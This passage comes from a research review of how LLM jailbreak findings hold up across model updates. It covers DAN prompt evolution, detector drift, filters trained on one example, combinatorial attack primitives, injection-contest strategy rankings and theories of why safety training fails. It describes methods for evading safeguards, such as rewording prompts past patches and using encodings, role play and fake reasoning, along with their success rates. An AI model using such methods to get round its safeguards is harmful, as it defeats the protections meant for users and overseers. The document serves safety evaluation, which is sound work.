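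The three levels of description therefore differed widely in how well they stayed predictive in this case. The word-repetition prompt stopped working on ChatGPT in 2023. The broader claim, that safety training hides memorised text without deleting it, correctly predicted leaks from models released more than a year later, but not which prompt would work or how much text would leak. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, a plain request was enough, so knowing about jailbreaks didn't help an attacker.

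### "Do Anything Now"

The ChatGPT case involves one exploit and one fix, but the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts went through many rounds of both. These prompts tell ChatGPT to play a character who doesn't have to follow the rules, and users began sharing them around the start of 2023. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped prompts with similar spelling and found 131 groups, each roughly a template and its variants.

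About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and people shared the prompts in these groups for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger groups. The group with the original DAN prompt first appeared on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching it. These figures measure how long people shared the prompts, which may be longer or shorter than the time the prompts worked. Some groups were still active when data collection ended.

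Users changed their jailbreak prompts as the models changed. The average length of new prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. One Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and moved them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Longer prompts were not significantly more successful, so the extra length may not have helped.

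The approach stayed the same. A second large group, which appeared a month after the first, added false claims about a special operating mode, and its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the original group. Other groups added a fictional world or a pair of characters with opposite views. The name "DAN" is among the ten most distinctive words in four of the eleven largest groups, and "BetterDAN" is in a fifth. When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for role play and games. This helps explain why the strategy is difficult to block, since a filter that rejected all role play would also reject many harmless requests.

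The researchers tested five prompts from each of the eleven largest groups and 129 prompts from smaller groups on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | Prompts from large groups, average | Best prompt from large groups | Prompts from small groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
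| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The researchers ran the same prompts on every version, so we can calculate retention. For the large groups, it was 98 percent from March to June but only 15 percent from March to November, because most of the prompts failed after a single update.

The column for plain questions shows that the November version answered forbidden questions as often as before, partly because many of them concerned topics on which it was permissive, such as legal opinions and political campaigning. Adding a jailbreak prompt now made an answer less likely, so the lift fell from plus 27 points in March to minus 31 in November. The model even refused to answer "what is 1 + 1" inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts, whatever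 the question.

Small changes in wording partly defeated the patch. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7 to 77.8 percent when the researchers altered 5 percent of its words, and to 85.7 percent when they altered 10 percent. Average success over all the prompts rose from 10.3 percent to between 27 and 39 percent, depending on the rewording method.

The averages are all below the 41.6 percent for plain questions, so rewording got the typical prompt past the block without making it more useful than simply asking. It also took around seven to ten rewordings, on average, to do better than the original prompt, so the reworded versions had more queries in which to succeed. But rewording did improve the best prompts, and a tester who replayed only the exact texts in November 2023 would have seriously underestimated them.

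### How a detector ages

The November safeguard failed on reworded prompts soon after its release. A filter can also lose accuracy gradually, without anyone attacking it, because the prompts people share keep changing. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to tell the two apart using only the first month of data, then tested it on the following months.

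The detector initially missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 percent. Both figures are for a false positive rate of one harmless query in a thousand. Malware detectors lose accuracy over time in a similar way.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. It classified the week's prompts, and they added these to the training data as if every label were correct. Over the whole period, the detector missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks, compared with about 4 percent without retraining. Retraining on human labels did no better.

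This is good evidence that the known types of jailbreak changed slowly. A detector can learn a new variant from its own labels only if it already detects most examples of it. If it catches 99 of 100, the next version trains on 99 correct labels and one wrong one, and can then detect the next small change. When the detector started with one week of data instead of a month, it made more mistakes and trained on those wrong labels. With monthly retraining, it caught 95.6 percent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, almost the same as the 95.5 percent without retraining.

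The method misses most attacks of a type the detector has never seen. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were missing from their data. It caught 14 percent of the GCG prompts that produced a harmful answer and 10 percent of the AutoDAN prompts that did. Retraining the detector on its own labels could therefore make it worse, because most of the new attacks would enter the training data labeled as harmless.

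A second detector tested a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a model gave a harmful answer, the detector separated the suspected template from the request, inserted ten other forbidden requests into the template, and checked whether the model answered those too. It caught 79 percent of the successful GCG prompts and 51 percent of the successful AutoDAN prompts, and its accuracy didn't decline over the ten months. It was worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, and it can act only after the model has answered.

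The dataset probably makes the drift look slower than it was. The researchers made 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by inserting different requests into only 76 templates, and they used votes on a jailbreak website to estimate each template's daily popularity. The detector therefore saw many of the same templates repeatedly. The researchers also left out multi-turn conversations and assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. The result is better evidence of how fast popular templates replace one another than of how fast a determined attacker could find a new one.

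### Learning a strategy from one example

Piet's team let the detector follow whatever users sent. A developer can instead try to get ahead of attackers by generating variants of each new attack. *RAPID RESPONSE* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six known strategies, including ciphers, conversations that escalate gradually, and prompts containing many examples of forbidden answers. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful attack. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations for other forbidden requests, and the researchers used these to build or train a defence.

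They tested each defence on new attacks of the same form and on variants that the defender had not seen, such as a cipher attack with a different cipher. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old. Five methods gave different results:

- **Fine-tuned filter.** The researchers trained a separate model to recognise the attacks and their imitations. After one example per strategy, attack success fell by 99.6 percent for the same form and 93.6 percent for unseen variants.
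- **Text patterns.** A language model wrote rules that match particular sequences of characters. With one example, these cut success on the same form to less than a fifteenth, but they did much worse on unseen variants.
- **Similarity classifier.** A simple statistical model compared prompts by numerical summaries of their meaning. It too lost much of its effect on unseen variants.
- **Filter with examples.** The filter saw the five most similar known attacks each time it checked a prompt. It lost less on variants than the text patterns did, but the fine-tuned filter was better.
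- **Added reminder.** The system attached a text to each prompt that reminded the model of its principles. This sometimes worked better on variants than on the original form.

Text patterns differ from the fine-tuned filter much as a prompt-level description differs from a strategy-level one. Both were highly effective against attacks that looked like the example. Only the filter had learned enough about the approach to stop most of the variants, in large part because of the imitations. Without them, the filter let through about 12 percent of attacks, averaged over both tests, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set.

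All five methods made the system refuse more harmless queries, and the fine-tuned filter had the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their previous level. They measured the increase on queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had also trained the defences on WildChat queries. They acknowledge that using the same source probably made the filter look better, so refusals could rise more for users whose questions differ from WildChat's.

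The unseen variants also belonged to strategies the defender already knew. Together with the GCG and AutoDAN results, this suggests that a filter can cover a whole strategy once someone has found one example, but offers much less protection against a strategy nobody has reported. The approach also depends on noticing the first success quickly. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to harms that build up over many conversations than to cases where one answer could do serious damage.

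### Filters and retraining since 2025

Developers now put filters trained against broad classes of attack around their main models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, check both the user's prompt and the model's reply. The company's Fable 5 also runs behind classifiers. Piet and colleagues point out that Constitutional Classifiers don't address how attacks change over time. Checking the reply should help, since a new way of asking for forbidden content can still produce much the same content. But an attack that also disguises the reply could get past both checks.

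This is a large improvement on the filters of 2023. Shen and colleagues tried three of them on their collection of prompts, which GPT-3.5 answered 68.5 percent of the time. OpenAI's own moderation tool lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, and the other two by 3 and 2 points.

Training the model itself against a class of attack can also work, but the effects on other classes are less predictable. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) studied an attack called AdvTok, which leaves the text unchanged but splits it into unusual tokens. Training on heavily altered splits lowered the attack's success with every training method in the study, but training on slightly altered splits gave no protection. The lower success rate was not due to the models refusing more often.

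Only one of the training methods also lowered the success rate of BEAST, a different token-level attack, on all three models, and it reduced the two smaller models' accuracy on standard tests more than the other methods did. Results for Charmer, which changes individual characters, were mixed. Three training runs with the same method but different random seeds left AdvTok with success rates between 1 and 8 percent. A developer who retrained a model twice in the same way could therefore find that an old attack succeeds noticeably more often against one version than the other.

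### Effects at each level

The table summarises what each kind of patch does to a finding, depending on how the tester recorded it.

| Patch | Exact string | Prompt or template | Strategy | Weakness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked string or text pattern | Stops it | Stops close copies, but rewording often gets through | Little effect | No effect |
| Filter retrained on a class of attacks | Stops most | Stops most | Stops most variants of known strategies, few attacks of a new type | No effect |
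| Model retrained for safety | Usually stops it, though a new search may succeed | Uneven; some templates keep working | Uneven | May shrink it or only hide it |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because testers see only whether attacks succeed. The entry for filters is certain, though, since a filter doesn't change the model's weights. If a developer removes or replaces the filter, or offers the same model through a service without it, every attack the filter blocked could work again. A tester who knows that a filter stopped an attack should not count the attack's failure as evidence that the model has improved.

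Retraining can stop plain requests or a standard search from working but leave a model open to templates or a better search, as with Qwen2 7B and SecAlign. The extraction studies show that fine-tuning can hide memorised text without removing it from the weights. A developer who wants to remove a weakness needs to test new attacks that rely on the same supposed cause and, if possible, check the mechanism directly, as researchers did with the neuron in Llama 2.

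### Do fixed attacks come back?

A clear case would be a prompt that works on one model, fails after the developer patches that model, and then works again on a later model from the same developer. None of the published results discussed here meets all three conditions, but a few come close.

GPT-3.5 is the best candidate for a patch that was later reversed. Its November 2023 version blocked most of the DAN prompts and was also the most robust GPT-3.5 version in Liu and colleagues' tests, but most of that gain was gone by January 2024. OpenAI may have loosened or removed a safeguard, perhaps because it blocked too many harmless requests. However, Liu's team generated new variants instead of replaying fixed prompts, and Shen's tests ended with the November version, so nobody showed that a particular blocked prompt worked again in January.

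Persuasive prompts likewise succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but there is no evidence that Anthropic had patched them specifically. Divergence appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash after OpenAI had stopped it in ChatGPT, which shows only that one company's fix doesn't protect another company's model.

Regression tests like OpenAI's would catch a blocked prompt that starts working again, but would miss the kind of reworded prompt that got past the November 2023 safeguard.

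## Strategy-level findings and the weaknesses behind them

The third tester wrote down only that the assistant reveals the secret word when the question comes inside a story. Rewording the story can't make that note outdated, because the note doesn't depend on the wording. But the note is useful only if another tester can tell which prompts it covers, and if stories work better than other approaches on the next model.

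### When two prompts share a strategy

A strategy-level description needs a usable rule for deciding which prompts it covers, such as "the request appears inside a story." "Be creative" isn't usable because two colleagues would sort the same prompts differently.

The rule should also specify the feature that makes the attack work. The third tester's stories may all have been long and polite as well as fictional, and the politeness may have mattered more than the fiction. A tester can check by ablation, changing one feature and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, did this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. One technique is to tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. It worked on 22 percent of the requests, but on only 6 percent when a plain greeting replaced the phrase. Another technique is to set rules that exclude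 the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25 percent of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

Two prompts share a strategy if they fit the same rule and depend on the same feature. If so, training a model to resist that feature should stop both. Wei and colleagues saw something close to this in Claude v1.3, a 2023 model that Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Three popular role-play prompts worked on 50 to 75 percent of harmful requests with GPT-4. On Claude, two of them never worked and the third worked on 9 percent. The prompts failed almost together despite their different wordings, so role play behaved like a single strategy. Claude also refused a harmless question placed inside these prompts. The training did little against other techniques, and the best combinations of those still worked on Claude for more than 80 percent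 of the requests.

### Is "use an encoding" one strategy?

An encoding rewrites text in another form, such as a cipher. It is easy to tell whether a prompt uses one, but success rates in the 2023 tests varied widely between encodings.

| Technique | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base64, a standard way to write data as text characters | 34% | 38% |
| ROT13, a simple letter cipher | 16% | 3% |
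| Leaving out vowels | 16% | 6% |
| Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols | 9% | 0% |

With only 32 requests, a gap of a few points means little, but the gap on GPT-4 between the first row and the last is larger, at 11 requests versus three. Details other than the choice of encoding matter too. Wei and colleagues tried four versions of the Base64 attack on GPT-4, with success rates ranging from 6 to 34 percent.

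An encoding works only if the model can read it and the model's safety training doesn't cover it. ROT13 mostly failed because the models couldn't read it. The researchers classed 62 percent of GPT-4's responses and 91 percent of Claude's as unclear, meaning they neither refused nor answered the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same trouble with Base64. Each encoding is therefore a separate strategy for an attacker, and a finding that doesn't name the encoding is of little use on the next model.

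The same encodings can behave like one strategy for a defender. Peng and colleagues trained a filter on one example per strategy and tested it on unseen variants, including attacks with a different cipher. The filter stopped most of these variants. Whether two attacks count as the same strategy can therefore depend on the patch as well as on the prompts.

Researchers categorise encoding techniques differently. Giarrusso and colleagues divide "encoding and obfuscation" into six techniques, one of which includes trigger phrases found by automated search. Dziemian and colleagues have one strategy for encoded or hidden text and another for switching languages. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, counts 17 ways to transform a request. Success rates for "encoding" therefore cover different prompts in different schemes.

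A prompt can also use several strategies at once. In Giarrusso and colleagues' student exercise, the counts for the seven families of techniques add up to 2,296 across only 1,364 conversations. The researchers also asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful attacks. It identified 22 percent of the families that people had labelled, and 26 percent when given the taxonomy. The task was hard because GPT-5 didn't see the assistant's final reply and had to judge which techniques would succeed. Still, anyone who tracks strategies with automatic labels should first check them against human labels.

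### FAR.AI's building blocks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests from June and July 2026. The researchers treated an attack as a combination of parts, which they call primitives, and collected 67 of them.

| Role | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work alone | A document with a missing part for the model to complete |
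| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the attack without carrying the request | A persona, or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text | An encoding, or an image of the text |
| Follow-up | 6 | Continues the conversation with a fixed message after the first reply | A request for more detail |

An attack in this test has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Most of these parts belong to the strategy level, but a fully specified combination belongs to the prompt level because it is a template with a slot for the request.

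Most of the parts come from papers, code repositories and online communities, but the researchers usually rewrote them. They expected exact copies to work less well because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. They think the mechanism is what transfers, and they treat public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". This view fits the history of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, but the tests don't measure how much the rewriting helped because the researchers didn't also run the original prompts.

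### Random and expert-guided combinations

The researchers built 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from parts that tend to work in practice. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They tested these on 24 new requests with the same threshold, then tested those that passed on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in at least one domain.

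| Model | Universal, random | Universal, expert-guided | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 70.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 44.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The expert pool was half the size of the random search pool, so the expert's advantage was larger than it looks from the raw counts. Per combination, the expert did about 12 times as well as random search on Grok and 26 times as well on Gemini.

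The lift column assumes a budget of one combination. Ten random combinations from the pool would have a 48 percent chance of including a universal one for Grok and a 17 percent chance for Gemini, while ten expert combinations would almost certainly include one for either model. With a hundred draws, random search nearly always succeeds on Grok, so the lift disappears. On Gemini, it succeeds 84 percent of the time, which leaves a lift of 16 points.

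The random combinations used the same 67 parts, so these figures measure the value of knowing how to combine them. A search with no knowledge of jailbreaks would have done worse. In chemistry and explosives, the two domains where the expert reviewers disagreed most about which requests were harmful, the models refused almost every request that came without an attack.

Both pools were also spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the choice of core strategy can't explain why 77 percent of one pool worked on Grok and 6 percent of the other. The difference must come from the supporting parts and how the expert fitted them together. For each part, the researchers calculated

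marginal lift = ASR of random combinations with the part − ASR of random combinations without it

The five parts that the expert favoured most, relative to random search, all had positive marginal lift. Five parts that the expert left out had almost no lift or made attacks less successful, so some of the gain came from leaving out parts that lowered the success rate. The third tester's note contains only the equivalent of a core strategy. If these results also hold for the secret-word game, the note is missing most of what separates a good attempt from a poor one.

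One person built the expert pool, so another expert might do much better or worse. But the expert's knowledge doesn't seem to have revealed new weak points. Across the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five domains, random and expert success rates ranked almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. The judge probably undercounted successes. In a 600-response sample, its labels matched human labels 89 percent of the time, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes and wrongly accepted only 2.3 percent of failures.

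### What the zeros mean

None of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, so the true share of universal combinations is probably below 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For the expert's way of combining parts, the limit is 0.6 percent. Even a 0.3 percent share of 100 million combinations would be 300,000 universal combinations.

The tests don't show that any of these strategies stopped working between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, or between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models had no universal combinations, but neither did the previous ones, and retention can't be calculated when the old model's rate is zero.

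The pass marks also affect the results, because a combination that worked on 30 percent of requests would normally drop out in the first round and count as a zero. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that involves revising prompts based on the target's replies, and they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. They tested the models through the companies' ordinary interfaces, so external filters may have stopped attacks that would have worked on the models alone.

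The zeros do show that a company can protect a model against all the publicly available parts, including many combinations it has probably never seen. By this standard, strategies that worked on Grok and Gemini were useless on two other models available in the same month. A strategy-level finding from one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another's. Timm and colleagues attribute the zeros to more than a year of work on layered defences, and their cost estimates show how uneven that work has been. Finding one universal combination by random search cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

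### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 are the one pair of successive models in the tests with successes to compare. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal combinations as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall.

A tester who found that a strategy worked on Grok 4.3 and expected it to work on the next model would have been wrong in biology and right in cybersecurity. The most likely explanation is that the developer, SpaceXAI, strengthened its protection for biology specifically, either in the model's training or in a filter. If so, the patch targeted the subject of the request rather than the strategies.

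The drop in biology may be smaller than it looks. A combination that fell from 80 to 70 percent success would no longer count as universal. The judge also performed worst in biology, where it missed about a third of real successes. If it missed a third of them for every attack, even an attack that always worked would score only 67 percent, below the pass mark. Ten combinations did pass on Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must have varied between attacks, but passing was clearly harder in biology than elsewhere. The counts also don't show whether the combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 in the other domains were the same ones that had worked on Grok 4.3.

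Even so, a strategy-level record should name the domain, because without it the Grok results look contradictory. Some techniques raised success in every domain on both vulnerable models, while others helped in only some domains. Expert-guided combinations were also more likely than random ones to be universal in three or more domains. A tester who has tried a strategy in only one domain can't tell whether it will work in others.

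### How 150,000 labels became 27 strategies

For the 2026 injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues derived their list of strategies from the submissions rather than starting with a list of techniques. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A program converted these to lists of numbers and grouped them by meaning into nearly 1,000 clusters. Gemini 3 Flash then named each cluster from ten random examples, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro condensed the names into a short list. The researchers checked the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

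They then assigned these strategies to every attempt in the contest, about four per attempt. The table shows the top four, the bottom two and two from the middle. The success rate over all attempts was 3.2 percent.

| Strategy | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning that imitates the model's own | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Telling the model not to think critically | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| Promises of reward or threats of punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
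| Fake formatting that imitates the structure of a conversation | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3.7% |
| Encoded or hidden text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Switching languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Success rates differed little between strategies. Twenty-four of the 27 had rates between 3.0 and 4.3 percent, so the best of them beat the average attempt by about one percentage point. The top rate would be uncertain by roughly 0.3 points either way if every attempt were independent, and it is more uncertain than that because some participants sent many versions of one attack. The order of the top four is therefore close to arbitrary. The bottom of the table is more informative, since emotional appeals clearly did worse than most strategies.

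The differences are small partly because some strategies are very broad. About half of all attempts had the label for claiming a valid reason for the harmful action, so that label's success rate could hardly differ much from the average. A typical attempt also has four labels, so each strategy's success rate includes successes that another strategy may have caused. Nobody tested the 27 strategies by changing one feature of a prompt and measuring the effect, as Wei and colleagues did.

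The ranking also changed with the setting. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies separately for agents that use tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one list. The ranking also varied by model family. Fake reasoning worked well against all families, fake formatting worked especially well against GPT and Claude models, and open-weight models were vulnerable to strategies that ranked low against other models.

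When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, fake reasoning was no longer the most successful strategy. It succeeded 27 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for three strategies that imitate tool commands, formatting or earlier messages. The researchers suggest that the expected reasoning format differs between models, so an imitation of one model's reasoning may not match another's. Most of the contest models also ran with reasoning switched off, so these data don't show whether fake reasoning would do better or worse with it on.

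### Rankings on three Claude models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that persuasive prompts worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Its full results can show whether jailbreak methods keep their rank from one model to the next.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
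| Tree search, which revises prompts after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, one prompt without revision | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The overall order stayed the same, which is some evidence for stability, but the gaps changed a lot. Tree search did about three times as well as persuasion on Opus 4.8, 12 times as well on Fable 5 and only slightly better on Fable 5.1. The order reversed in one domain, requests about crime and economic harm, where tree search led by 11.5 to 4.9 percent on Opus 4.8 but persuasion led by 15.7 to 11.3 percent on Fable 5.1.

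As with the two Grok models, success rates changed in different directions across domains. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the success rate of tree search fell from 11.4 to 0.6 percent for cybersecurity but rose from 5.4 to 7.3 percent for political and informational harms. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the rate roughly halved for child safety and rose in most other domains.

The study also separates empty responses, which can never count as successes, from other failures. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91 percent of the prompts, Fable 5 to 56 percent and Fable 5.1 to 76 percent. Among prompts with a non-empty response, tree search succeeded 10.1 percent of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent on Fable 5, so its apparent decline between these models came almost entirely from the larger number of empty responses. Persuasion's success rates still differed widely after the same correction, at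 3.1 percent on Opus 4.8, 0.7 percent on Fable 5 and 9.5 percent on Fable 5.1. The correction is imperfect because the prompts that Fable 5 answered may have been milder than the ones it didn't.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also less certain because the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used a newer model to write the attacks in that round. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed, so the institute treats the direction of the change as reliable but not its size. A better attacker probably doesn't explain the whole change, because child-safety attacks became less successful.

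### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

If rankings of strategies shift this much, it might be better to record the weakness each strategy exploits. Wei and colleagues proposed two such weaknesses in 2023, and later taxonomies still refer to them.

They call the first one competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text naturally, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. The technique with the agreeable opening is an example. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, so it writes the opening, and after such an opening a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In outline, that objective is

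score = reward for preferred answers − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Safety enters only through the reward, and the other two terms pull the model back towards ordinary text prediction. A larger model with the same objective would have the same conflict.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read a format in which it never learned to refuse. Base64 is the main example, and the more capable model was easier to break with it. GPT-4 could follow Base64 and gave a harmful answer to 34 percent of the requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow it and gave one to 3 percent.

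Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks, which tests the ideas better than explaining old attacks does. The best public role-play prompt worked on 75 percent of requests with GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. The researchers' strongest combination worked on 94 percent with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude v1.3. On 317 requests that they hadn't seen while designing it, the rates were 93 and 87 percent. Knowledge of the supposed causes thus led to attacks that worked on both companies' models, while the popular prompt worked on only one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers tried many designs and reported the best.

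Some strategies don't fit a single cause. Giarrusso and colleagues match encoding to mismatched generalisation and goal conflicts to competing objectives, but they don't assign their other five families to either. Base64 seems to involve both causes. It worked best when the model also had to answer in Base64, and Wei and colleagues think this is because the opening of an encoded reply doesn't steer the model towards refusal.

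### What the two causes predict

If competing objectives cause these weaknesses, the same strategies should keep working on new models, with new wording, as long as developers keep training models this way. The clearest early statement of this idea came from Wei and colleagues, who pointed out that the principles behind attacks on GPT-3 still worked on GPT-4, although particular prompts needed changes. The theory could also explain a return of old strategies, because making a model more willing to answer shifts the balance between the objectives. Fable 5.1 answered more prompts than Fable 5 and was more open to persuasion, which is consistent with the theory, but the study did not test this explanation.

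Researchers can describe nearly any successful jailbreak as a conflict between helpfulness and safety, so the theory is testable only if it predicts what happens when the conflict goes away. Ablations can test that prediction for single prompts. Wei and colleagues suggested building safety into pre-training, which would allow a test on whole models. If the resulting model were just as vulnerable to the same strategies, the conflict between the stages of training would not have been the cause.

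Mismatched generalisation makes the more specific prediction that safety training on one format should protect that format and similar ones, but do less for distant ones. The retraining of Qwen2 7B fits this, since refusals rose far more for some kinds of attack than for others. It would count against the theory if a model that had only seen refusals in plain language refused equally well in every format it could read.

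Wei and colleagues also warned that more capable models would be open to attack through more formats. This hasn't happened with encodings on the best-protected models. Fixed templates and encodings worked on at most 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although these models can read far more than GPT-4 could. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the warning applied only if developers failed to extend safety training. Filters may also have helped. But someone who recorded "mismatched generalisation" in 2023 and expected encodings to remain a good attack would have been badly wrong about these two models.

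*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the hypothesis that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because safety training did not cover the combination. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable to many combinations, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500. Deployed models are therefore not inevitably more vulnerable to combinations than to single techniques.

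Wei and colleagues could confirm their ideas only indirectly, because they had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. It tries to define the two causes more precisely in terms of which domains of language each stage of training covers. A tester could then predict which formats should be weak, but would need knowledge of the training data that outsiders rarely have.

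### The shared-representation view

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) draw a different conclusion from their distillation test. They argue that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalise. In their view, models with similar representations share this flaw.

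Their similarity score is the share of nearest-neighbour links between prompts that two models have in common:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

Identical representations would score 1, but few pairs of models scored above 0.5. Distillation from another model family raised the score, but distilling a larger Llama model into a smaller one barely changed it. According to the researchers, this is because models in one family often already share training data or descend from one another.

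This view predicts that old attacks will keep working on a retrained model that represents text much as its predecessor did, and that extra refusal training alone won't remove the flaw. *One Leak Away* supports the first prediction for light retraining. It trained a simple predictor on the original model's representations and the outcomes of attacks on several fine-tuned copies. The predictor then predicted, with substantial accuracy, which attacks would work on a copy left out of its training data. The paper suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the relevant structure in place, though a developer's safety training may change it more.

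The second part is harder to defend. Claude v1.3 resisted almost all role-play attacks, and safety training made Qwen2 7B much more resistant, but nobody measured how much the representations changed in either case. Large changes would make the results compatible with Angell and colleagues, while very small ones would mean that similarity can't be the whole explanation.

The two views could both be partly right. Safety training may leave gaps, as Wei and colleagues think, and models that represent text similarly may have gaps in the same places. But the two groups give different advice. Wei and colleagues want safeguards as sophisticated as the model, and warn that a weaker filter can miss a request it can't decode. Angell and colleagues recommend external filters because they doubt that training the model can remove the flaw.

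To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train copies of one open model to refuse role play, measure how similar each copy's representations are to the original's, and replay role-play attacks and unrelated ones on every version. If role-play attacks failed even on copies whose similarity stayed near 1, while the other attacks kept working, the gap in safety training would be the better explanation. Role-play attacks failing only on copies whose representations had moved would favour Angell and colleagues' explanation. For now, a tester can show by ablation which feature of a prompt matters on the current model, but the weakness behind it remains a hypothesis.

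## What malware classification shows about levels of description

Security companies were choosing between exact and general descriptions of attacks long before language models existed. They describe malware (malicious software) so that a detector will recognise it next time, and malware authors change their programs to escape detection. Some studies follow malware and its detection over several years, so they test general descriptions for longer than most studies of prompts can. The comparison is imperfect because a malware description has to match new programs, while a red team's finding has to keep working on a new model.

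### Hashes, signatures, behaviour and families

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's entire content. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, as David Bianco explained in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). A hash therefore identifies one exact file, much as a token-level description identifies one exact string. To find slightly altered copies, investigators use a "fuzzy" hash, which stays similar when the file changes only a little.

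A byte signature is a pattern of bytes that appears somewhere in a file. Antivirus products search files for these patterns, as does YARA, a tool that lets analysts write their own. A signature still matches if the malware author changes other parts of the file, so it is closer to a template with a slot.

A behavioural description states what a program does, for example that it checks which apps are running and then starts recording sound. Many different files can behave this way, just as many differently worded prompts can carry out the same strategy.

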